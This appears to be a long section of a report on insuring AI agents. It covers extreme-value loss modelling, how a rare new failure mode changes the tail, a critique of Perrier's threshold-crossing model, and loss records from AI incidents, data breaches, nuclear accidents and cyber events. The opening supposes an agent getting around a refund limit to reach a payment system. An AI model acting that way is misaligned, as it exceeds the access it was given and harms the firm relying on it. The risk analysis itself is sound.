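The single firm in the first table loses $15,000 if the refund limit holds and $600,000 if the agent gets around it and reaches the payment system. If q, the probability that the agent does so, is 1%, the expected loss is $20,850. If a new model is much better at hacking and q rises to 20%, the expected loss is $132,000, even though the refund limit is still set at $500.

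Past claims may give little warning of this. If q is 1%, there is about a 60% chance that a record of 50 failures contains only $15,000 losses.

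## How a loss tail is fitted, and what a new kind of failure does to it

An insurer can't work out the chance of a $600,000 loss from a record that contains only $15,000 losses. Most records are more varied, and if one includes some large losses, statisticians can use them to estimate the chance of even larger ones, usually with a method called *peaks over threshold*. The method suits losses that all come from one process, but it can fail badly when a new kind of failure appears.

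### Peaks over threshold, step by step

*Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) applies the method to 2,156 Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, each of more than 1 million kroner in 1985 prices. In its example, an insurer wants to sell an excess layer, which here pays only the part of a loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only six of the losses fall in that range, and the largest loss on record is 263 million.

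1. *Choose a threshold u.* McNeil first tried 10 million kroner. Of the 2,156 losses, 109 are exceedances, meaning that they are above the threshold.
2. *Subtract the threshold from each exceedance.* A loss of 25 million becomes an excess of 15 million.
3. *Fit a curve to the excesses.* The standard curve is the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), which gives the chance that an excess is larger than y as

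   P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

   The scale σ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape parameter ξ determines how slowly it falls. McNeil chose the values that make the recorded excesses most probable, which were σ = 6.98 million and ξ = 0.497.
4. *Read off a large quantile.* The chance that a loss X is larger than x is the share of losses above the threshold times the chance of a large enough excess:

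   P(X > x) = (109/2,156) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

   Setting this to 1 in 1,000 and solving for x gives about 95 million kroner.

A record of this length should contain about two losses above 95 million, so the 95 million estimate is still near the upper end of the data. The same formula gives a 1-in-10,000 loss of 306 million, which is larger than any fire loss in the record.

The fitted curve also gives a price for the excess layer. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, write the expected payment per loss for a layer from r to R as

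expected payment = ∫ from r to R of P(X > x) dx

For the layer from 50 to 200 million kroner, McNeil's curve gives an expected payout of 0.13 million kroner per recorded loss. With about 196 recorded losses a year, the insurer should expect to pay about 26 million kroner a year. A premium would also need to cover risk and expenses.

### What the shape parameter measures

Far above the threshold, a GPD with positive ξ behaves like a Pareto tail, in which P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a) and a = 1/ξ. A larger ξ means the chance of a loss greater than x falls more slowly as x increases.

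| ξ | Pareto exponent a | How much rarer losses become at ten times the size | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 1,000 times | finite | finite |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 times | infinite | finite |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 16 times | infinite | finite |
| 1 | 1 | 10 times | infinite | infinite |

The last two columns follow from the formulas for the GPD's mean and variance, which Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) give in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*. The mean excess, σ/(1 − ξ), grows without bound as ξ approaches 1. The variance, σ²/((1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)), also grows without bound, but as ξ approaches 0.5.

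Some insurers charge the expected payment plus a multiple of the variance. For a layer with no upper limit, the variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, so this rule gives no usable price. McNeil's estimate of ξ for Danish fires is 0.497, just below that threshold.

Even simple quantities can have an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of 1/U, where U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that 1/U is larger than x is 1/x, so ξ = 1. Every draw is finite, but the average never converges, because draws large enough to raise it again keep occurring. The average of a million draws is typically about 7 higher than the average of a thousand.

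Albrecher and Beirlant cite marine liability insurance claims with estimates of ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, so it is doubtful whether those claims have a finite mean. They say reinsurers usually take over such risks for a negotiated premium.

When ξ is 0, the GPD is an exponential curve, whose tail is much lighter. When ξ is negative, losses have a finite maximum, σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

### The theorem behind the curve

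Statisticians have a mathematical reason to prefer the GPD to other curves that fit the same data. Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, established that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold follow a GPD more and more closely as the threshold rises. Pickands notes that this class includes all the common continuous distributions.

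An earlier paper, *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971), explains the idea with a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If the distribution of its remaining life approaches a stable shape as t grows, then that shape must stay the same, apart from a change of scale, after the bulb burns a while longer. De Haan showed that for quantities without an upper limit, only exponential and Pareto-type curves have this property.

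The same holds when an insurer raises a threshold. If excesses over 10 million kroner follow a GPD with ξ = 0.497 and σ = 6.98, then excesses over 20 million follow a GPD with the same ξ and σ = 6.98 + 0.497 × 10 = 11.95. McNeil's separate fit above 20 million gave ξ = 0.684 and σ = 9.63. That fit used only 36 exceedances, and its ξ has a standard error of 0.28, so the difference from the calculated values could easily be chance.

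The theorem concerns a single distribution. To apply it, McNeil assumed that the losses were independent, of the same general type, adjusted for inflation, and drawn from one unchanging distribution. He thought this was plausible for Danish fires but not certain, because buildings may have become more expensive or safety measures may have improved over the eleven years.

The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that no known result fills this gap, so analysts choose thresholds case by case. If the threshold is too low, the GPD may not describe the excesses well, and if it is too high, there are too few excesses to fit. McNeil's results, in millions of kroner, show how much depends on the choice:

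| Threshold and data | Exceedances | ξ (standard error) | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 147 | 770 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 103 | 477 |
| 10, without the largest loss | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 77 | 201 |
| 10, with an extra loss of 350 | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 118 | 469 |

One extra fire raises the 1-in-10,000 estimate by more than half, even though the record contains more than 2,000 losses from a fairly stable process. An insurer of AI agents is unlikely to have that many losses on record or a process that stable.

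### Adding a new kind of failure

Suppose a new model generation fails in a way that earlier generations did not. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

Let one unit be $10,000, and let every failure cost at least one unit. Ordinary failures have a Pareto tail with exponent 3, and the new ones have a Pareto tail with exponent 1.2. The new kind makes up a share w = 0.001 of all failures. The losses are then a mixture of two distributions:

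P(X > x) = (1 − w) × x^(−3) + w × x^(−1.2)

Most of the new failures look unremarkable. Half of them cause losses of less than 1.8 units, compared with 1.3 units for ordinary failures. Their average loss is 6 units instead of 1.5, but they are so rare that they raise the average over all failures by only 0.3%, from 1.5 to 1.5045 units, which an insurer following the average claim would not notice.

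The tail looks different. The two kinds contribute equally to it where

0.999 × x^(−3) = 0.001 × x^(−1.2)

Multiplying both sides by x^3 and dividing by 0.001 gives x^1.8 = 999, so x = 999^(1/1.8), or about 46 units. Among losses above 46 units ($460,000), new failures outnumber ordinary ones, and their share grows as the threshold rises.

A record of 1,000 claims contains one new failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. If there is one, it has only about a 6% chance of costing more than 10 units, a size that about one ordinary loss in the same record will also exceed. So the new failure probably doesn't stand out. The expected number of losses above 46 units, of both kinds together, is

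1,000 × (0.999 × 46^(−3) + 0.001 × 46^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.02

The insurer would need about 50,000 claims to expect a single loss from the range where the new kind dominates.

Now suppose the insurer sells cover for the part of each loss above 1,000 units ($10 million), with no upper limit. Integrating the tail from 1,000 upwards gives the expected payment per failure:

- Before the new kind appears, it is 1,000^(−2)/2 = 0.0000005 units.
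- Afterwards, the new kind adds 0.001 × 1,000^(−0.2)/0.2 = 0.001256 units.

Losses above 1,000 units become about 250 times as frequent, and the average amount by which they exceed 1,000 units becomes about 10 times as large, so the expected payment per failure is about 2,500 times the old value. For every 1,000 failures, the insurer used to expect to pay $5 and should now expect to pay about $12,600. If the new generation also fails half as often, the expected payment per task increases about 1,250-fold.

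The multiple depends heavily on the exponent assumed for the new kind. If the exponent is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the new kind raises the expected payment about 127-fold, and if it is 2, the payment only triples. An insurer who knew the new kind's exact share would still need to know how heavy its tail was to set the price.

The result also depends on both kinds of failure starting at one unit. If every new failure cost at least 100 units, the expected payment would rise about 630,000-fold, but the insurer would be more likely to notice the new failures. A record of 1,000 claims would have a 63% chance of containing a loss above 100 units, while ordinary failures alone would produce one in only about 1 in 1,000 such records. A cluster of losses starting at 100 units would also violate an assumption of Lam and Mottet's method, which avoids choosing a curve such as the GPD but assumes that the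 tail has no sudden bump.

### Why ξ jumps and quantiles do not

The mixture has a GPD tail too, and its ξ is that of the new failures. De Haan proved that excesses approach a Pareto-type curve with exponent a if and only if

P(X > tx) / P(X > t) approaches x^(−a) as t grows, for every positive x

In the mixture, the ordinary term shrinks much faster than the new one as t grows, so the ratio approaches x^(−1.2). This happens for any share w above zero, even one in a billion. So ξ jumps discontinuously from 0.33 when w is zero to 0.83 when w is above zero.

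By contrast, a quantile, such as the loss exceeded with probability 1 in 1,000, changes continuously with w. This is because, for any fixed size x, P(X > x) changes in proportion to w.

| Share w of new failures | ξ | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss | 1-in-a-million loss | Expected payment above 1,000 units, relative to w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 115 | 252 |
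| 0.001 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 23.5 | 324 | 2,513 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 12.4 | 49.8 | 2,154 | 25,120 |

Any given quantile barely moves if w is small enough, but for any fixed w, however small, some sufficiently extreme quantile moves a great deal.

Changes in the quantiles and the expected payments affect an insurer because they determine the money it pays and the reserves it holds. The jump in ξ does not affect it directly. If w were one in a billion, ξ would already be 0.83, but the new kind of failure would dominate only above about 100,000 units, or $1 billion, and the expected payment above $10 million would rise by only 0.25%. The insurer should fear a steep rise in w, which can happen between two releases when agents become able to complete a long harmful sequence.

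The exception is when the new failures have ξ of 1 or more. Their mean is then infinite, and so is the mean of any mixture that includes them, so the expected payment on cover with no upper limit jumps from a finite amount to infinity as soon as w is above zero. The expected payment on cover with an upper limit is still continuous in w.

This result bears on the dispute about emergent abilities. If older models really lacked the ability behind the new failures, then w was zero, and ξ jumped when the ability appeared. If the apparent jump was a metric artifact, and older models had the ability but used it successfully only once in a billion failures, then ξ was 0.83 all along. In both cases, the expected payment above 1,000 units rises about 2,500-fold when w reaches 0.001, so the premium is the same.

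The fitted ξ can differ from the true one because an insurer can estimate it only from the losses it has. At around 10 units, the tail of the mixture with w = 0.001 falls about as steeply as a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.35. The equivalent ξ is 0.48 at 46 units and doesn't reach 0.83 until about 1,000 units. An insurer with 1,000 claims would fit its curve mostly to losses below 10 units and would probably estimate something close to the old 0.33, with a large sampling error. If it extended a tail with exponent 3 to 1,000 units, it would expect a loss above that size once in a billion failures, when the true rate is about once in 4 million.

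This can happen even if the process never changes. If the new failures have always made up 0.1% of the total, the claims come from one unchanging distribution, as the theorem requires, but a good fit needs a threshold far above the data. If the new failures arrive with the next generation, the distribution changes, and no number of earlier claims would help. An insurer with a good fit to its old claims can't tell from the fit whether it faces either problem.

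The kind of failure with the heaviest tail also continues to determine ξ after safeguards improve. If better safeguards prevent 99% of the new failures, w falls from 0.001 to about 0.00001, and the expected payment above 1,000 units falls from about 2,500 times its original value to about 26 times. But ξ stays at 0.83, and would return to 0.33 only if the new failures stopped entirely. A regulator or insurer who judged safety by ξ alone would miss the improvement.

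### Losses with a maximum

Real losses have an upper limit. A firm can't lose more money than it has, and a fire can't destroy more buildings than there are. Albrecher and Beirlant describe two ways to include this limit in the tail.

*Truncation* rules out losses above a fixed maximum. The theorem then gives ξ = −1, whatever the tail looks like at smaller sizes, because losses in a narrow range just below the maximum are spread almost evenly, and an even spread is a GPD with ξ = −1. *Tempering* allows losses of any size, but beyond some size their probability falls faster than in a Pareto tail, perhaps because insurers inspect the largest claims more carefully. In the forms of tempering that Albrecher and Beirlant describe, ξ is 0.

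Either kind of upper restriction on all losses removes the jump in ξ. If no loss in the example can exceed 10,000 units ($100 million), ξ is −1 both before and after the new failures arrive. An insurer would not have felt the jump in ξ anyway. It would still feel most of the rise in the expected payment above 1,000 units, which increases about 660-fold even with the maximum.

A maximum still makes the mean and variance finite, and it reduces the expected payment after the new failures arrive to about a quarter of what it would be without one. It helps more when it is closer to the amount at which the cover starts. For example, if the contract pays nothing beyond 2,000 units of loss, the expected payment rises about 435-fold instead of 2,500-fold.

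Insurers can sometimes see the effect of a maximum loss in their data. Albrecher and Beirlant report that German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 followed a Pareto tail except for the 15 largest, which were smaller than that tail would imply. The estimated maximum loss in a year was 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Norwegian fire claims fitted a tempered tail with a Pareto exponent of about 1.2, the same as that of the new failures in the example, so such an exponent is plausible over part of the range.

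An insurer can estimate a maximum loss this way only if some recorded losses come close to it. If all the recorded losses are small, the insurer has to get the maximum from another source, such as a contract or a transfer limit.

### Perrier's critical threshold

The heavy tail of the new failures is an assumption in the mixture. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive that tail from the jump. If the derivation worked, any sudden change in an AI system's behaviour would be a reason to expect extreme losses.

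Perrier's model describes an AI system with a control parameter θ, which varies at random and might represent the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system. As long as θ is below a critical value θc, the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above θc, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a new state x, which could measure how far its goals have drifted from the intended ones. Y increases with x. Perrier takes this set-up from catastrophe theory, which studies systems whose resting state can vanish when a parameter changes slightly.

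His theorem states that for large y,

P(Y > y) = P(θ ≥ θc + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an extreme loss would then be practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Perrier adds that the losses have a GPD tail, and that ξ can be matched to 1/(mp). Here m is the power that connects the state to θ, and p is the power that connects the loss to the state.

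To get a shrinking offset, the proof assumes that x grows without bound as θ falls towards θc. Under this assumption, the most harmful systems would be those just past the threshold.

Perrier's working example does the opposite. It is a *fold*, in which the system behaves like a ball settling at a low point of the landscape

V(x) = x³ − θx

The landscape is flat where 3x² = θ, and its low point is at x = √(θ/3). The critical value is θc = 0. Just above it, the new state is close to zero and grows in proportion to the square root of θ (so m = 1/2), which means a system just past the threshold barely differs from a safe one. The example also lacks the safe state that the model starts from, because the landscape has no low point when θ is negative.

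The same mismatch appears in the offset. If x is proportional to (θ − θc)^m and the loss is x^p, then

Y is proportional to (θ − θc)^(mp)

and a loss of y requires θ to exceed θc by an amount proportional to y^(1/(mp)). Perrier derives this expression for η(y) himself. But it grows with y, while the theorem needs it to shrink. With m = 1/2 and p = 2, for example, a loss ten times as large requires θ to be ten times as far past the threshold.

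In the fold, the tail of the loss depends on how far θ can go beyond the threshold θc, so crossing the threshold doesn't create a heavy tail. If θ has a maximum, so does the loss. If θ − θc has a Pareto tail with exponent b, then P(Y > y) is proportional to y^(−b/(mp)), and ξ = mp/b. Perrier does say that the result requires a distribution of θ with a suitable tail, but that means the heavy tail was already in θ.

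### When the response does diverge

Perrier also lists a form with a negative power, which fits the assumption of his proof, but he doesn't work it through. Suppose that above the threshold

x = C × (θ − θc)^(−m) and Y = x^p

with C, m and p all positive. The loss is larger than y exactly when

0 < θ − θc < C^(1/m) × y^(−1/(mp))

This range shrinks as y grows, as the theorem requires. But the theorem's inequality points the wrong way, because extreme losses occur when θ is inside the range, not beyond it. As printed, the inequality would make the chance of a loss above y approach the chance of crossing θc as y grew.

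If the probability density of θ is continuous and has a positive value f(θc) at the threshold, the chance of landing in a narrow range is about f(θc) times its width:

P(Y > y) ≈ f(θc) × C^(1/m) × y^(−1/(mp))

This is a Pareto tail with exponent a = 1/(mp), so the shape parameter ξ is 1/a = mp. Perrier mistakenly gives ξ as 1/(mp), which is the exponent. With m = 1/2 and p = 1, the correct ξ is 0.5 and the mean loss is finite, but his formula gives a ξ of 2 and an infinite mean.

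The next table compares the two responses for these values of m and p, assuming that C = 1 and that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 beyond the threshold.

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of being this close or closer | Loss if the response grows from zero | Loss if the response diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

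When the response grows from zero, no loss is larger than 1. When it diverges, there is a 1% chance of a loss above 10 and a 0.01% chance of a loss above 100, although θ has the same distribution in both cases. An ordinary, bounded parameter can therefore produce a heavy tail, but only if the response diverges.

Divergence seems unlikely for most abilities. An agent that can barely complete a 32-step attack will usually fail, and a more capable agent will do more damage, so harm should grow as ability rises past the threshold.

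Divergence is easier to imagine in failures that spread. Suppose each compromised system leads on average to R more, each of those to another R, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total number of compromised systems is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which grows without bound as R approaches 1. If R were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across incidents, these expected totals would have the same distribution as 1/U, with ξ = 1 and an infinite mean. In practice, only a finite number of systems can be reached, so the loss has a maximum. Perrier's paper contains no data on whether AI failures behave like this, and he leaves it to future work to connect his equations to real systems.

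One part of his argument holds for both kinds of response. Since the loss is zero below the threshold, the chance of any given loss can't be greater than the chance of crossing it, so keeping θ well below θc limits the chance of extreme losses. In the mixture, the chance of crossing corresponds to w, and the response above the threshold, together with the distribution of θ, determines ξ. If every crossing cost exactly $5 million, the system's behaviour would still jump, but its losses would have no heavy tail.

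## What loss records show for AI and for comparable technologies

Estimating the size of a loss tail, and the share of failures that are of a new kind, requires records of real losses. Records for AI are short, and few are in dollars. Cybercrime and nuclear power have longer records, which show what happened to the severity of losses as the number of incidents or the technology changed.

### Incidents and use since 2023

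Trout and colleagues find that AI incidents are growing more slowly than AI use. They compare two indexes, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: press-reported incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection partly compiled by volunteers), lawsuits over generative AI, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. The use index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on models. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8, about 20% of the use index, which was 19.3.

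The direction of this result is fairly robust. The 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% when the researchers left out one series at a time. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases, and missing data for 2023 explain at least part of the exception.

Leaving out series doesn't correct errors that most of them share, though. The company figures include harm that the companies prevented, and rise when a company puts more effort into detection. Press reports probably miss a growing share of incidents as AI failures stop being news. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%.

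Most of the use index also measures consumers talking to chatbots, not businesses running agents. An insurer of agents can infer that failures have probably become less frequent per unit of use, but not by how much. Trout and colleagues add that the ratio contains no information about the distribution of losses.

### The largest loss in a growing record

The growing number of incidents could by itself explain some of the rise in severity that they also report, from a chatbot's refund error to wrongful-death suits. If losses have a Pareto tail with exponent a, the expected number of losses above x in a record of n is proportional to n × x^(−a). The largest loss is typically near the size at which this number is about 1, so

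largest loss is proportional to n^(1/a)

Doubling the number of incidents therefore multiplies the typical largest loss by 2^(1/a), even if the distribution of severity stays the same.

| Pareto exponent a | Growth in typical largest loss if incidents double | Growth if incidents rise 3.8-fold | Chance that next year's largest loss is over ten times this year's, if incidents double |
|---|---|---|---|
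| 3 | 1.26 times | 1.6 times | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 3.0 times | 11% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 6.7 times | 29% |

A run of worsening records is also weak evidence that incidents are becoming more severe, because a growing number of incidents makes new records more likely. Suppose there are 100 incidents in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the third, and losses follow the same distribution each year, whatever its shape. The largest of all 700 losses has a 400/700 chance of falling in the third year, and the largest of the first 300 has a 200/300 chance of falling in the second. The worst loss therefore has a 38% chance of rising two years in a row, compared with 17% if the number of incidents had been constant.

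However, the change that Trout and colleagues describe is too large for growth in the number of incidents to explain easily. Going from a $1,000 refund to a $10 million settlement, to use invented figures, is a 10,000-fold increase. With 3.8 times as many incidents, the largest loss would grow by that much or more only about once in 17,000 cases if the exponent is 1.2, and about once in 170 if it is 0.7.

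This calculation assumes, with little reason, that each case was the largest loss of its time. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of incidents involving AI and other automated systems. One entry, a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew, is rated 4 out of 5 for physical harm. By that rating, failures far more serious than a wrong refund were already happening four years before the Air Canada case. Trout and colleagues also mention multibillion-dollar copyright cases only in a footnote, because those cases concern how developers trained the models.

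The amounts aren't comparable either. A court ordered Air Canada to honour the refund, whereas Trout and colleagues estimate that the wrongful-death suits "could" settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. The sequence shows that people now use chatbots in situations where an error can cost far more, which is a good reason to expect larger losses, although it doesn't measure them.

### What incident databases can support

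The number of reported incidents depends on how often systems fail per unit of use, how much people use them, and how likely a failure is to be reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that databases can't measure risk unless analysts can separate these factors. The AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, relies on media reports and so overrepresents high-profile cases relative to minor ones.

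Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of miles driven, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues had no comparable measure of use for deepfakes, so they estimated it from the number of GitHub users who had starred popular deepfake software, which is a poor proxy.

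Severity is even harder to measure. The version of the MIT tracker that Giudici and colleagues used has 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. Most incidents therefore caused little direct financial harm, though many were never likely to cause any. Misuse by malicious actors accounts for 567 incidents, and failures and limitations of AI systems for only 314.

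The ratings put incidents in order but don't say how far apart they are. A rating of 5 is worse than a 4, but it might be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. This is fatal for estimating a tail. Suppose every incident caused at least a level-1 loss, so that about 1 in 150 reached level 5:

| Assumed size of a level-5 loss, relative to level 1 | Pareto exponent that fits | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
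| 10 times | 2.2 | finite |
| 100 times | 1.1 | finite |
| 10,000 times | 0.54 | infinite |

The same ratings fit a tail that an insurer could easily cover and one with no finite mean.

A much larger collection does have a measurable heavy tail, but in the amount of press coverage per incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find AI incidents in English and Chinese news, then grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. Incidents had 4.9 reports on average and 151 at most, and about 30% had only one. The number of reports per incident roughly followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. If that is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual in such fits, the Pareto exponent is about 1.5.

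News coverage is a poor measure of an incident's cost. An airline's small refund can make headlines around the world, while a company that loses $2 million through a misdirected payment may tell only its bank. The number of reports for the most-covered incidents also depends on how the software groups reports. An early version with a looser matching rule put more than 260,000 reports into one incident. The final version compared each report with the 150 closest matches from each of two searches, which may be why no incident has more than 151 reports.

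To fit a loss tail for each model generation, an insurer would need four things: the dollar amount of each loss, the model involved, how much customers used that model, and a complete record of losses above some threshold. No public source has all four. The fields that Giudici and colleagues describe include the alleged developer and the year, but not the model version. Zhang and colleagues label incidents with the EU AI Act's risk categories rather than dollar amounts, and the model that assigns the labels is right only about 54% of the time.

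*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* states that no histories of settled claims for AI agents exist yet, so it uses rules and simulations to estimate dollar losses. Insurers may have recorded some losses from agents as ordinary cyber or professional-liability claims, because a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI could cover an agent's mistake. Trout and colleagues report that such policies accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

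Even perfect records would contain too few severe losses to compare model generations reliably. If the tracker's ten most severe financial incidents had dollar values and were spread evenly over five model generations, each generation would have two. McNeil had 36 Danish fires above his highest threshold and still got a very uncertain estimate of the shape parameter.

### Stolen identities: many more breaches, the same tail

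Other technologies have longer records. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States. It measures each by the number of identities lost, such as credit card or social security numbers. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million.

The number of breaches grew faster than exponentially until July 2006, then levelled off. The sizes of breaches above about 70,000 identities followed a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. This distribution did not differ significantly before and after July 2006, or between businesses, schools, government bodies and medical institutions.

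An exponent below 1 means that the average breach size does not converge as the record gets longer. The total number of identities lost grows roughly as t^(1/0.7), so doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if breaches occur at a constant rate. An insurer tracking the average breach size would see it rise year after year and could easily conclude that hackers were getting better at stealing data, although neither the rate of breaches nor the distribution of their sizes had changed.

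Maillart and Sornette suggest a reason the tail was so stable. The largest breaches grew with the size of the organisation, roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3. They infer that once hackers have broken in, stealing many identities takes about as much effort as stealing a few, so the size of a breach depends mainly on how much data the victim holds. Better hacking tools could make breaches more common without changing how many records a typical hospital or retailer keeps.

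That makes the precedent relevant to some AI failures. If an agent leaks a customer database, the loss depends on the database's contents, however capable the agent is. The precedent is less relevant when one faulty model affects thousands of firms, because the size of a single victim no longer limits the loss.

The evidence for stability also has limits. Plots of the distribution from one period against those from others gave roughly straight lines with a slope of 0.9 ± 0.3, where identical distributions would give 1, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. The data also measure losses in identities rather than dollars, and the exponent for financial losses may differ.

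### Nuclear accidents: a lower median and a heavier tail

Nuclear power is the opposite case. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. It estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for each death. It compares accidents costing more than $20 million before and after 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

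| | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents above $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost | $283 million | $77 million |
| Shape of the tail | exponential | Pareto, exponent 0.5 to 0.6 |

Nuclear accidents became less frequent per reactor, and the typical accident became much cheaper, but the tail of the cost distribution became far heavier. Its exponent is 0.55, so accidents that cost ten times as much are only 3.5 times as rare. The 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

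Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as a success for insurers. After Three Mile Island, operators set up an institute, backed by a mutual insurer, to inspect plants and share data on incidents, and serious incidents such as partial core melts fell sharply. An insurer who judged the industry by accident frequency and the median claim would have seen only improvement, but those measures don't show how costly the worst accidents are.

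The evidence that the whole distribution changed is reasonable. A statistical test gave a 1.5% chance of a difference this large if both sets of accidents came from the same distribution. However, the researchers chose 1980 after seeing that the data seemed to change around then, which makes the result look stronger than it is. They also think the industry began reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median even if nothing else had changed.

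Better reporting of small accidents can't explain a loss as large as Fukushima's, but the evidence that the tail changed rests on a few very large losses. The test used to detect the change is also more sensitive to the middle of a distribution than to its tail. If the post-1980 tail had applied all along, 44 accidents would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including one above $100 billion. Extreme accidents may therefore have been possible before 1980 but not yet happened. Either way, an insurer relying on the earlier record would have underestimated extreme losses.

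The severity distribution seems not to have changed after 1980. Accidents in the 1980s and those from 1990 to 2014 were almost indistinguishable in severity (p = 0.98), despite the reforms that followed Chernobyl in 1986. A severity distribution can therefore change once and then remain stable for decades. This pattern is more useful to an insurer than constant change, but it is hard to recognise at the time.

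Even the heavy Pareto tail may understate the worst nuclear accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest are "dragon kings", outliers produced by a different mechanism from the rest. On this view, a radiation release above some threshold becomes a runaway disaster. This resembles a mixture of distributions in which one component is a new kind of failure, but very few accidents support it. Fukushima's share of total losses does not settle the question, because the largest loss typically makes up about 45% of the total under a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.55.

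Failures can also become less severe as they become less frequent. Trout and colleagues describe how American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled claims and used them to write safety standards. Deaths from anaesthesia fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

In these histories, the frequency of incidents was a poor guide to the severity of the worst ones. Data breaches became far more common while the distribution of their sizes stayed the same, and nuclear accidents became rarer while the worst ones became more extreme. The fall in AI incidents per unit of use, even if it is as large as Trout and colleagues estimate, should therefore do little to reassure an insurer worried about extreme losses.

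### From small cyber losses to a $200 billion event

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate extreme cyber losses and assumes that nothing like the nuclear change will happen. Only 24 cyber events in about 30 years have caused catastrophic losses, which the paper defines as roughly $1 billion or more. That is too few to fit the tail of the loss distribution, so Henderson, Solomko and colleagues looked for smaller events of the same kind, which they call cyber kittens.

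The researchers used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit at least two organisations, and found over 150. The claims also included four catastrophes. The largest by number of victims was the attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit. Because insurance payments are a distorted measure of the full economic loss, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims that year.

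The victim counts fitted a power law with a Pareto exponent of 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. The researchers extrapolated by refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data and averaging the results. They valued a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Economic loss | Average time between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
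| 1 | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber risk is comparable to other risks insurers already cover, because five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost over $100 billion.

This depends on small and large events having the same distribution, and on that distribution staying the same over time. The first assumption has some support, since all four catastrophes were among the ten events with the most victims and a power law passed the usual test of fit. But two curves with lighter tails fitted about equally well, and a $200 billion event would be much rarer under either of them. The researchers chose the pure power law as a worst case, but it is only the worst of three curves fitted to known kinds of event,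 so it doesn't limit the damage an unknown kind could do.

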